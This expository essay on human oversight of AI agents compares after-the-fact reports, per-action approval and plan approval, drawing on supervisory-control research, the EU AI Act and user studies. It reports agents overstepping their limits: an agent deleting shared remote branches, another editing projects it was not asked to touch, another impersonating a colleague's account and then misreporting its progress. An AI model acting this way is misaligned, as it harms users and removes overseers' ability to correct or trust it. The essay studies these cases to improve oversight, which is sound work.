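# Human oversight of AI agents that report after they have acted

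## What changes when a person learns of an action only afterwards

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and has some authority to influence what it does or what results. Much of the thinking on oversight concerns systems that make recommendations. For example, a program scores university applications, and an admissions committee accepts or disregards the scores before any applicant gets a letter. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task by taking actions itself, sometimes for hours, and its user may not learn of those actions until the work is over.

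Anthropic's guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. An action, which developers call a "tool call", is a step that reaches outside the agent's own text, such as a command, a file edit or a web request. The software around the model, called the harness, can log these actions in the order they ran. The agent does not write this log, but it does write the report, a message that tells the user what it did and what resulted. The report is usually much shorter than the log.

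Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal records in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Developers keep local branches on their own machines, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones.

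Anthropic puts this down to overeagerness: the model grasps the goal, tries to help, and goes further than the user would have allowed. Such actions are hard to spot because there is no hostile reasoning to find, only ordinary problem-solving carried past the user's authority. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible and does not report whether anyone got the branches back. (A colleague with a recent copy could upload it again, provided somebody asks before that copy goes too.)

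### Four views of the same deletion

Suppose first that the agent had worked under pre-action approval, stopping before each action until a person agreed. The user would have seen the delete command itself, with the server's name somewhere in it, and could have refused it in a few seconds. That is the most direct view of the error available, but the user could still have missed it. If the command contained a pattern instead of a list of names, the user would have had to work out which branches it matched.

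An intent preview lets the user decide before the agent acts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Plan Mode shows the user the whole intended course of action, which the user can edit and approve before anything happens. How much this helps depends on how the plan is worded. In an invented example, a plan to "find branches with no recent work and delete them" repeats the ambiguity of the request, whereas a plan to "delete 14 branches from the shared server" exposes it. However, the agent may not have listed the branches when it writes the plan, in which case it cannot say how many it would delete.

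With bounded autonomy, someone decides beforehand what the agent may do without asking. If the agent had been barred from deleting anything on the server, it would have stopped before the deletion, and the user would have seen a question or a refusal. Without that limit, the user would have seen nothing until the end. (Anthropic has since built an automatic check that would block this deletion.) How the limit is enforced also matters. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instructions that people give coding agents, notes that the harness enforces some checkpoints while others exist only because an instruction asks for them. An instruction to "ask before deleting" depends on the agent following it, while a server that refuses deletions will refuse them however the agent reads the request.

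Suppose a user has only the report, and it reads "Cleaned up 14 old branches." If the user meant local branches and the agent deleted branches on the server, the user will still take this for success. This is a silent error, because no test fails and no warning appears. The log contains the facts, but the user would need a reason to open it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) begins with a similar case, in which the tests pass and a reviewer examines a compact diff (a list of changed lines), but nothing establishes that the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. In the branch example there isn't even a diff, because deleting a branch on a server changes no line of code.

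### Supervising a machine from a distance

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they began to operate mechanical arms under the sea and to plan for work in space, with delayed signals and poor video links. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), a master's thesis at MIT, proposed that the human become a "supervisor" rather than an "operator". The supervisor would issue complex instructions, confident that the remote machine would either execute them or, if it could not, request new ones. The branch deletion fits neither outcome, because the agent was able to execute the instruction, so nothing prompted a request, but what it executed was probably not what the user meant.

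McCandlish's supervisor, Thomas Sheridan, spent much of the following decades working out what he called human supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it strictly as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The computer closes the loop by measuring the result of an action and correcting the next one without going back to the person. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command fits the definition well.

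The supervisor's five functions are to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) is the source of the word "teach", which means giving the machine its commands, and it lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate job. For the user with too many branches, planning is deciding which ones count as old, and teaching is typing four words. Monitoring would be watching the commands as they run, intervening would be stopping the deletion, and learning would be writing "local branches" next time.

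Sheridan and Hennessy attach a time scale to each of these functions. Monitoring and small adjustments run in a short loop, intervening and instructing again in an intermediate one, and learning lessons for the next plan in a long one. When a person first learns of an action from a final report, the short loop is gone, and they can only read about what happened. Of the three kinds of intervention Sheridan and Hennessy list, they can no longer stop the task or take emergency action, only make repairs. The outcome then depends far more on the teaching beforehand, which in this case was four words long.

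A supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system, and might be unable to absorb it all even with full access. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted machines to condense results for the supervisor, as human staff do for their manager, with a second mode of display for anyone who needed the detail. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* lists the contents of such a summary as accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, with raw sensor data on request. Today's agents use much the same arrangement, with a report for the summary and a log for the detail. The entry for concerns is the weak point, because an agent that detected no problem during the run has none to list, and the supervisor then has no cue to request the raw data.

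### Ten levels, and the five that differ in when the person hears

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a scale of automation that people still use. The right-hand column shows how the scale applies to the branches.

| Level | What the computer does | The branch request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user finds and deletes the branches |
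| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every branch |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the old ones |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes a set to delete |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It deletes after a "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It deletes after a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs | It deletes, then reports the deletion |
| 8 | Acts, and informs if asked | It deletes, and answers a question about it |
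| 9 | Acts, and informs if it chooses | It deletes, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It deletes without any account |

The machine can do identical work at levels 5 through 9, using the same command to delete the same branches. The levels differ in when the person hears of the deletion, and whether they hear of it at all. Up to level 6, the person's "no" prevents the deletion, but from level 7 on it can only start a repair.

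An operator also needs enough time to decide whether to use a veto. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe two modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system, both of which let the operator prevent a launch. In "management by consent", the operator must approve a launch (level 5). In "management by exception", the operator had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision (level 6), which was too short to rule out a false target or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. Crews typically left the system in management by exception. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the chapter links the friendly-fire incidents to the automatic mode. Although those crews could formally prevent a launch, they had so little time that they were close to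 level 7, where the operator learns of an action only afterwards.

Cummings and colleagues place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6, so an agent that reports afterwards is above that range. Its exact level is less clear than the table suggests. The agent that reported "Cleaned up 14 old branches" fits three levels. It always sends the user a report, which is level 7. Anyone who looks can find the command in the log, which is level 8. But the report mentions the key fact, that the branches were remote, only if the agent includes it, which is level 9.

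Shneiderman (2020) objects more fundamentally that the scale treats automation and human control as two ends of one line. He separates them into two dimensions and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. The branch case gives him some support. If the server refuses every deletion, the agent can do everything else unattended while the team keeps full control over the branches, an arrangement that no single number can describe.

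*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the fourth, the user is an "approver", whom the agent involves when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or encounters a condition the user set earlier. At the fifth, the user is an "observer", who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. The switch can stop an agent during a run, but it doesn't help a user who opens the logs after the run has ended.

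### What makes oversight effective

None of these scales shows whether the person's involvement does any good. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and treats "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. It defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if four conditions hold, each to a degree that suits the context.

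The person needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone whose stop button does not work. The person also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which covers the ability to judge, keep paying attention and carry out their decisions. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and are not, for example, mainly trying to finish the work.

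Learning of an action late can weaken the first condition, causal power, but need not remove it. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as oversight and list undo options among the things that give a person causal power. The user whose colleague still has a copy of the branches has lost only some time. If the agent had emailed a confidential file to a customer, even a prompt and careful reader could do almost nothing about the disclosure itself. A person's power after the fact therefore depends mostly on how much of the damage can be reversed. It also requires that an objection have some effect, and Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected step from executing.

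A short report reduces the user's epistemic access. A user who does not know that the branches were remote cannot know that there is a risk, let alone that a phone call to a colleague would reduce it. Losing knowledge and losing control may also make each other worse. In the drone experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers feel, not about how many errors they catch, but people who feel that a result has little to do with them have less reason to read a log.

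A late report can improve the user's self-control. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as an inhibitor, and they warn that a normal person's mind wanders when oversight is too uneventful, as when someone watches an agent work for 40 minutes. Reading a report afterwards avoids both problems. After a long run of accurate reports, however, the user may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues think this could count as a failure of self-control or as a drift in intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that interface designers can work against the drift by making the overseer's job more motivating, though designers cannot rule out ill intent.

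Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, the user who was told of the deletion afterwards, in one sentence, bears little responsibility for the deletion itself and more for the vague request, which they controlled throughout.

### Time to correction

Lateness can be put as a sum. The time to correction is the time from an error to the moment a correction takes effect, and for an agent that reports only at the end it has four parts:

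time to correction = rest of the run + wait until someone reads the report + time to notice the error + time to act on it

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 3 actions a minute for 40 minutes and makes an error at minute 5. The user reads the report two hours after the run ends. By then the agent has taken 35 × 3 = 105 further actions, seven-eighths of the run's 120, and 35 + 120 = 155 minutes have passed since the error. If the user then needs 10 minutes to find the problem and 15 to fix it, the error is corrected three hours after it was made.

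A user who reads the report as soon as it arrives saves two hours but prevents none of the 105 actions. Reducing that number requires interrupting the run. If the user checked at minute 10 and caught the error, that would limit the further actions to 15. An approval prompt that the user reads properly would leave none, because the error would not happen.

How much harm the 105 later actions add depends on the mistake that came before them. A deletion is complete at once, and the agent may spend the remaining 35 minutes on harmless tidying. In that case the two-hour wait probably matters more, since colleagues keep working and one of them may discard the last copy of a branch. But if the agent was wrong early on about which version of a file is current, all 105 later actions could rest on that mistake, and someone would have to go through them to find out which did.

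The time it takes to notice a mistake is the hardest part to estimate. The ten-minute figure applies only if the report contains a clue. "Cleaned up 14 old branches" contains none, so the mistake goes unnoticed until a colleague looks for a branch and finds it gone, which could be the same afternoon or the following month.

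## The case for approving each action before it is taken

Supporters of pre-action approval point out that a refused action leaves nothing to correct. Their case is strongest for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer.

Undoing an agent's error can fail even when a backup exists. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of agent systems, including whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it. It would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the figures do not show how often agents do permanent damage.

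A second argument is that the user knows things the agent does not. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone asked to approve the renaming would have seen that it would not help the agent reach Alex. Much of what a user knows about colleagues, customers and half-finished work is not in any file the agent could read, and the user may not think to mention it until a specific action reminds them of it.

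Approval also makes consent explicit. A "yes" to a particular delete command leaves much less doubt about what the user authorised than an instruction to "clean up old branches". The harness can record who answered, when, and what the prompt displayed. If the branches turn out to matter, the team can use that record to establish whether the user agreed to the deletion or the agent inferred permission.

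Few people want to approve every action in advance. Anthropic, which built an automatic check to take over routine approvals, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. Some users want to approve more than that. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 22.4% of software practitioners refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them.

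### From proposal to answer

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. When the agent proposes an action, the software first applies deny rules, which block dangerous actions unconditionally, and then allow rules, which let low-risk actions through without asking anyone. Anything that neither set covers goes to a person for approval. Whoever writes the rules sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong.

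In the branch example, an allow rule would probably cover listing the branches, because listing changes nothing. A deny rule might protect the project's main branch. The command to delete the old remote branches matches neither rule, so the harness pauses the agent and shows the user a prompt. The harness runs the command only if the user approves it; otherwise, the agent receives the refusal much as it would an error message. Some tools also let the user approve similar actions for the rest of the session or longer, which in effect adds a new allow rule in the middle of a task.

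The rules therefore determine which decisions reach the person. If the team had allowed every command that begins with "git", the name of the program that manages branches, the deletion would have gone ahead without a prompt. Stricter rules would have caught the deletion, but they would also stop many harmless commands. Huang and Zhou add that rules with very fine distinctions have another problem, which is that someone has to maintain them.

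A refusal can also be ambiguous. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging with it. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may object to opening that one file, or to any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users say which they mean. Otherwise, a refusal blocks one action but may not prevent the result the user was worried about.

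### What the person has to go on

The person judges a description of the action, and there are three common kinds. The first is the raw command. It is exact, but a user who doesn't know the syntax learns little from it, and a pattern like the one in the branch deletion can slow down even an expert.

The agent's own explanation is easier to read. It might be, for example, "Remove old branches that are no longer needed." This gives the purpose, so the user can check whether the action fits the request. But as with a vaguely worded plan, any misunderstanding of the request will probably carry over into the explanation, and the user may be approving the deletion of branches that only the agent thinks are unneeded.

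A predicted effect comes closest to what the user needs to know: "Deletes 14 branches from the shared server. Three contain work that exists nowhere else." A user can judge that without reading code, but the harness has to work it out by expanding the pattern in the command and comparing the branches. It may have no reliable way to predict the effect of a script that downloads and runs other software, and a prompt can omit an action's effect on files entirely.

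Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings when it cannot. This seems sensible, since prompts for a harmless edit and a permanent deletion can otherwise look much the same. But people might not read a warning placed lower in the prompt. In the survey, 31.8% said they check the file that the request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

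### What practitioners grant and refuse

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the real rates of carelessness are probably higher.

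The answers were more consistent about what people would grant.

| Request or circumstance | Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly bounded access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
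| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root or "sudo" access (full control of the machine) | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Many of these preferences could be turned into rules. Someone who always permits reading within a project and never permits root access gains nothing from being asked about either repeatedly. Deletion is harder to settle in advance, because most respondents are wary of it but fewer than a quarter rule it out. One interviewee asks the agent to explain why something should be deleted and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally, with backups in case of a mistake.

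The row about fit with the task gives the best reason to ask a person. Whether an action suits a request depends on what the user meant, which a list of permitted commands does not contain. Several interviewees had given an agent access to a workspace and then found that it did more there than they had asked. One agent, asked to change a single project, also changed others in the same workspace. Its permissions allowed this, but a user asked to approve the first stray edit could have stopped it.

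### How often deployed agents stop for a person

Companies that run agents for real users have tended to let them take only a few steps on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In interviews, teams said they set these limits because the problems were complex, the agents' plans varied from run to run, and long runs took time.

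Some of the 20 teams interviewed use approval in the strict sense. One team's agent helps keep a company's systems running by recommending fixes, which engineers carry out. Another team gives its agent read-only access, so it can write a bug report for an engineer but cannot change the live system. Agents that serve outside customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.

Allowing ten steps between interventions is very different from requiring approval for every action, since an agent could delete the branches at step three and not stop for a person until step ten. The survey also dates from July to October 2025, before agents routinely worked for hours, and it drew on the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, the survey shows that many teams with working products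 chose frequent human involvement, even though it somewhat limited what their agents could do.

### What European law asks of an overseer

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

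Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require people to approve each action in advance, and one form of oversight it provides for, reversing an output, happens after the fact. It requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

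Whether Article 14 of the AI Act covers an agent depends on what the agent is for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists sorting job applications and scoring credit among the high-risk uses, so an agent doing either would probably fall under Article 14, while one that tidies branches would not. The article does not yet apply to these high-risk uses, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

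### Green's objection

Laws of this kind assume that people can oversee automated systems effectively. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people generally cannot. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". A person who approves everything is enough to satisfy the first kind. The other two kinds depend on people knowing when the machine is wrong, and Green finds little evidence that they do.

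Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from the recommendations of risk-assessment software, but often in order to detain people whom the software would have released. Explanations did not help people make better use of predictions in the studies Green cites, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify, which bodes badly for a law that relies on overseers remaining aware of it. (Green does report one exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.)

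Green's second objection is that oversight rules let the people who choose a faulty system shift blame to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he himself had put the system's error rate at 96%. The objection also applies to the argument from consent. A log showing that the user clicked "yes" protects the user only if the prompt made the deletion clear, and otherwise mainly protects the company that wrote the prompt.

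The usual reply is that approvals should be few and reserved for serious actions. Huang and Zhou include allow rules in their gate because people who see too many prompts start to approve by reflex. Jarmak would let an agent earn more freedom one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another, and would always require approval for some actions. The Alex Turner run suggests that this might take few prompts. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A gate that required approval for outside changes would have stopped the agent before the first of these.

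Showing people fewer prompts does not improve their judgment. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, people explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overreached. But Green's evidence comes largely from predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will offend again. Approval probably works best for questions such as whether a branch is on the shared server, which a prompt can show, and whether the user wanted it deleted, which the user knows better than any machine.

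Someone must also decide in advance which actions are grave. The branch deletion began as a tidying job, so a rule based on the task's importance would have allowed it. Green wants government agencies to publish evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. For an agent, similar evidence could come from a trial that mixes known bad actions into the approval prompts and measures how many the approvers refuse.

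## The case for approving a plan instead of each action

An approval prompt covers one command at a time, and a user can answer 40 of them without considering whether the job as a whole makes sense. Approving a plan replaces these small decisions with one larger decision about what the agent should achieve and roughly how. The user's judgement is most useful for this decision, because they know what they wanted and the agent has to infer it. They also make it while the request is still fresh in their mind.

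The other argument for approving a plan is that it saves work. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magentic-UI* that, because an agent's run can last from minutes to hours, settling a misunderstanding beforehand takes far less work than correcting the result. For example, if the user explains at the start that "old branches" means local ones, nobody has to restore deleted remote branches.

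Some people already work this way. Mars rover teams have little choice but to send their vehicle a plan of commands. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that planning jointly with the agent was one of at least four ways they oversaw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists reviewing plans before execution among the forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting each action.

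### What an early correction is worth

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a correction loses its value. Each task was missing a piece of information, which the agent received partway through the run in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. The experiment covered 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs. For tasks with an unclear goal, the table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

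| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks with online tools (MCP-Atlas) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On the short tasks, about three-quarters of the benefit was lost by the 30% mark. On code repair, even a very late correction was much better than none, although the paper's abstract says that clarifying after the halfway point is worse than never asking. The jump at 70% is probably due to the small samples. A third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, showed no reliable effect of timing when goals were unclear, but agents rarely succeeded at those tasks even with full instructions.

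Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound. Let V(0) be the value of a clarification before work begins, and let C(t) be the share of the work done by time t that depends on the missing information. The value of the clarification at time t is at most V(0) × (1 − C(t)). If 75% of the work depends on the wrong goal, at most a quarter of the value is left. The bound assumes that nobody can undo the dependent work. An edit to a file is easier to undo than a sent email, which may be why late corrections still helped with code.

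Agents could ask for the missing information, but the models in the experiment did so late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a compulsory preview still has the advantage of not depending on the agent to notice that something is unclear.

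### Four kinds of preview

The errors a preview can expose depend on what it contains. The request to "clean up old branches" could go wrong in at least four ways. The user may have wanted to merge unfinished branches rather than delete them (a wrong goal). They may have meant only the branches on their own machine (a wrong scope). The pattern the agent uses to select branches may match one that somebody still uses (a wrong argument). Deleting a branch from a hosting service can also close a colleague's open request to merge it (an unexpected side effect).

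| Preview | Wrong goal | Wrong scope | Wrong argument | Unexpected side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated goal: "Delete branches nobody needs" | Yes | Only if it names the place | No | No |
| List of steps: "Find branches untouched for six months, then delete them" | Yes | Only if a step names the place | Rarely | Only if the agent foresaw it |
| Exact next action: the delete command | Sometimes | Yes, for that action | Yes, if the user can read it | Rarely |
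| Dry run: "Would delete these 14 branches from the server" | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Only if the simulation covers it |

A user can read and correct a restated goal in seconds, but the user and the agent might both accept "delete branches nobody needs" while one interprets it as branches on a laptop and the other as branches on a server.

A list of steps also lets the user correct the method. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent might plan to search Amazon. The request is clear, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step. A list is more informative if the agent has examined what it will be working on before writing it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a planning agent for Microsoft Excel that can read the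 user's workbook but cannot change it. With similar read-only access to the server, an agent could count the branches first and put the number in its plan.

Under pre-action approval, the user sees the exact next action but not how it fits with the others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) takes its title from this problem, in which each step may be allowed even though the steps together produce a forbidden result. Its fullest approval screen therefore links the proposed action to earlier ones and to their combined consequences.

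A dry run simulates an action and shows its predicted effect, which an approval prompt may leave out. Git's dry-run option would list the branches it was about to delete from the server. It would not show that the colleague's merge request would close, because the hosting service does that, not Git. A dry run can also go out of date before the real action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that windows and other software change independently of the agent, and that some effects become visible only after a command has succeeded. Many actions have no useful dry run. For example, an agent can show an email before sending it, but not what the customer will do with it.

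### How Magentic-UI plans with the user

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research in which a person and a team of AI agents plan a task together. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. When a user enters a request, the Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a plan. To draft it, the Orchestrator can search the web or retrieve a plan saved from an earlier task.

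Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. For a request to make a file of the latest papers on computer use, the first step has the web agent search for papers, and the second has the coding agent write a file with each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link. The user can edit the steps directly, comment on them in a message or request a new plan. The Orchestrator revises the plan after each round of changes, and work starts only when the user presses a button or types "accept".

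The Orchestrator also follows the plan during the run. It tracks the current step and repeatedly checks whether that step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan has failed, the Orchestrator writes another and needs the user's approval again.

Some actions still need the user's approval after they have accepted a plan. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a separate AI model judges doubtful cases such as clicking a button. A user who has accepted a plan to delete old branches would probably still get a prompt before the agent deletes them.

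Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plans in ordinary language so that users could read and edit them easily, but such plans cannot include alternatives or parallel steps. Longer plans also take more effort to review, and an agent may do more within a step than the description suggests. The plans in the researchers' tests were short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of tasks.

The 12 participants in an hour-long study often edited plans before accepting them, usually to add personal preferences. Several found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too many ideas, and three were disappointed when the agent did not take up their changes. One participant admitted being lenient with the plans because the system was new to them.

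Magentic-UI's success rate on 162 questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when an AI model played the part of a well-informed user. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agents got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, so the test does not isolate the effect of planning.

### What a 39% rejection rate shows

Data from a widely used product seem to favour approving plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

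That is plausible, but the same gap could appear if users examined every decision with equal care, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single decision, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection to a plan with n decisions is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% when n is about 16. A plan for a moderately complicated change to a program could easily contain that many.

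The two kinds of request also differ in what they contain. Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Plans may need more changes, particularly if people use them mostly for difficult jobs. A user may also reject a plan over a small detail while overlooking a serious mistake. To tell scrutiny apart from these other causes, researchers need to use plans whose flaws they already know.

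### Do people trust the right plans?

In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an AI assistant. The assistant's initial plans were flawed for three tasks and sound for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them unchanged. Within each half, some participants checked every step as the assistant carried it out, while others let it run automatically. The four groups had 60 to 64 people each.

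Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if a participant trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a plan of lower quality. The ranges below cover both the group that checked each step and the group that did not.

| Task | Initial plan quality (out of 5) | Well-placed trust without editing | Well-placed trust with editing | Plan quality with editing |
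|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–20% | 13–27% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay credit card debt | 3 | 11–21% | 17–20% | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 3–10% | 7–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 80–90% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 82–90% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 81% | 75–85% | 4.6–4.7 |

Across all six tasks, well-placed trust averaged 50% or 51% in every group. Someone who trusted every unedited plan would have scored exactly 50%, and results on the individual tasks suggest that most people came close to this, trusting sound and flawed plans alike. Being able to edit the plans made no overall difference. He and colleagues think the plans were too plausible, since even the flawed ones had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required.

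Lack of use does not explain this result, since 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. Their changes improved the flawed currency plan but made all three sound plans worse on average. The rate of successful execution rose from zero to 10–13% for the currency task but fell from 89–95% to 75–82% for the alarm task. Participants who could edit also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

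The experiment is a limited test of plan approval today. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old at the time, and acted only in a simulation. The currency plan was flawed because one step combined two transactions. To spot this, participants had to remember from the tutorial that the software could carry out only one action per step. Most importantly, the tasks came with complete instructions, so participants had few wishes of their own to add. They were checking someone else's plan for faults, whereas the owner of the branches would know something that the plan left out.

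### Correcting the task without improving trust

A preview can be useful even if it doesn't help people learn when to trust the agent. The participants who split the currency step got their second transaction, whatever they believed about the plan as a whole. On this view, a preview should count as successful if it brings the final task closer to what the user wanted.

The Excel study by Kumar and colleagues gives this argument some support. Each of 24 people did one task with a planning mode and another with an agent that started work immediately. Participants directly answered 88 of the planning agent's 99 questions, and these answers supplied 44% of the requirements they expressed in that mode. With planning, only 14% of requirements came up after the agent had begun to edit the spreadsheet, compared with over 41% when the agent started immediately.

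But most of this correction happened before there was a plan to approve. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to. The finished spreadsheets were much the same in both modes. Planning reduced later rework from 2.2 rounds to 1.4 on average, but the whole task took 10.4 minutes instead of 8.8. Planning first could still save the user time when a mistake would waste an hour of the agent's work or delete something permanently.

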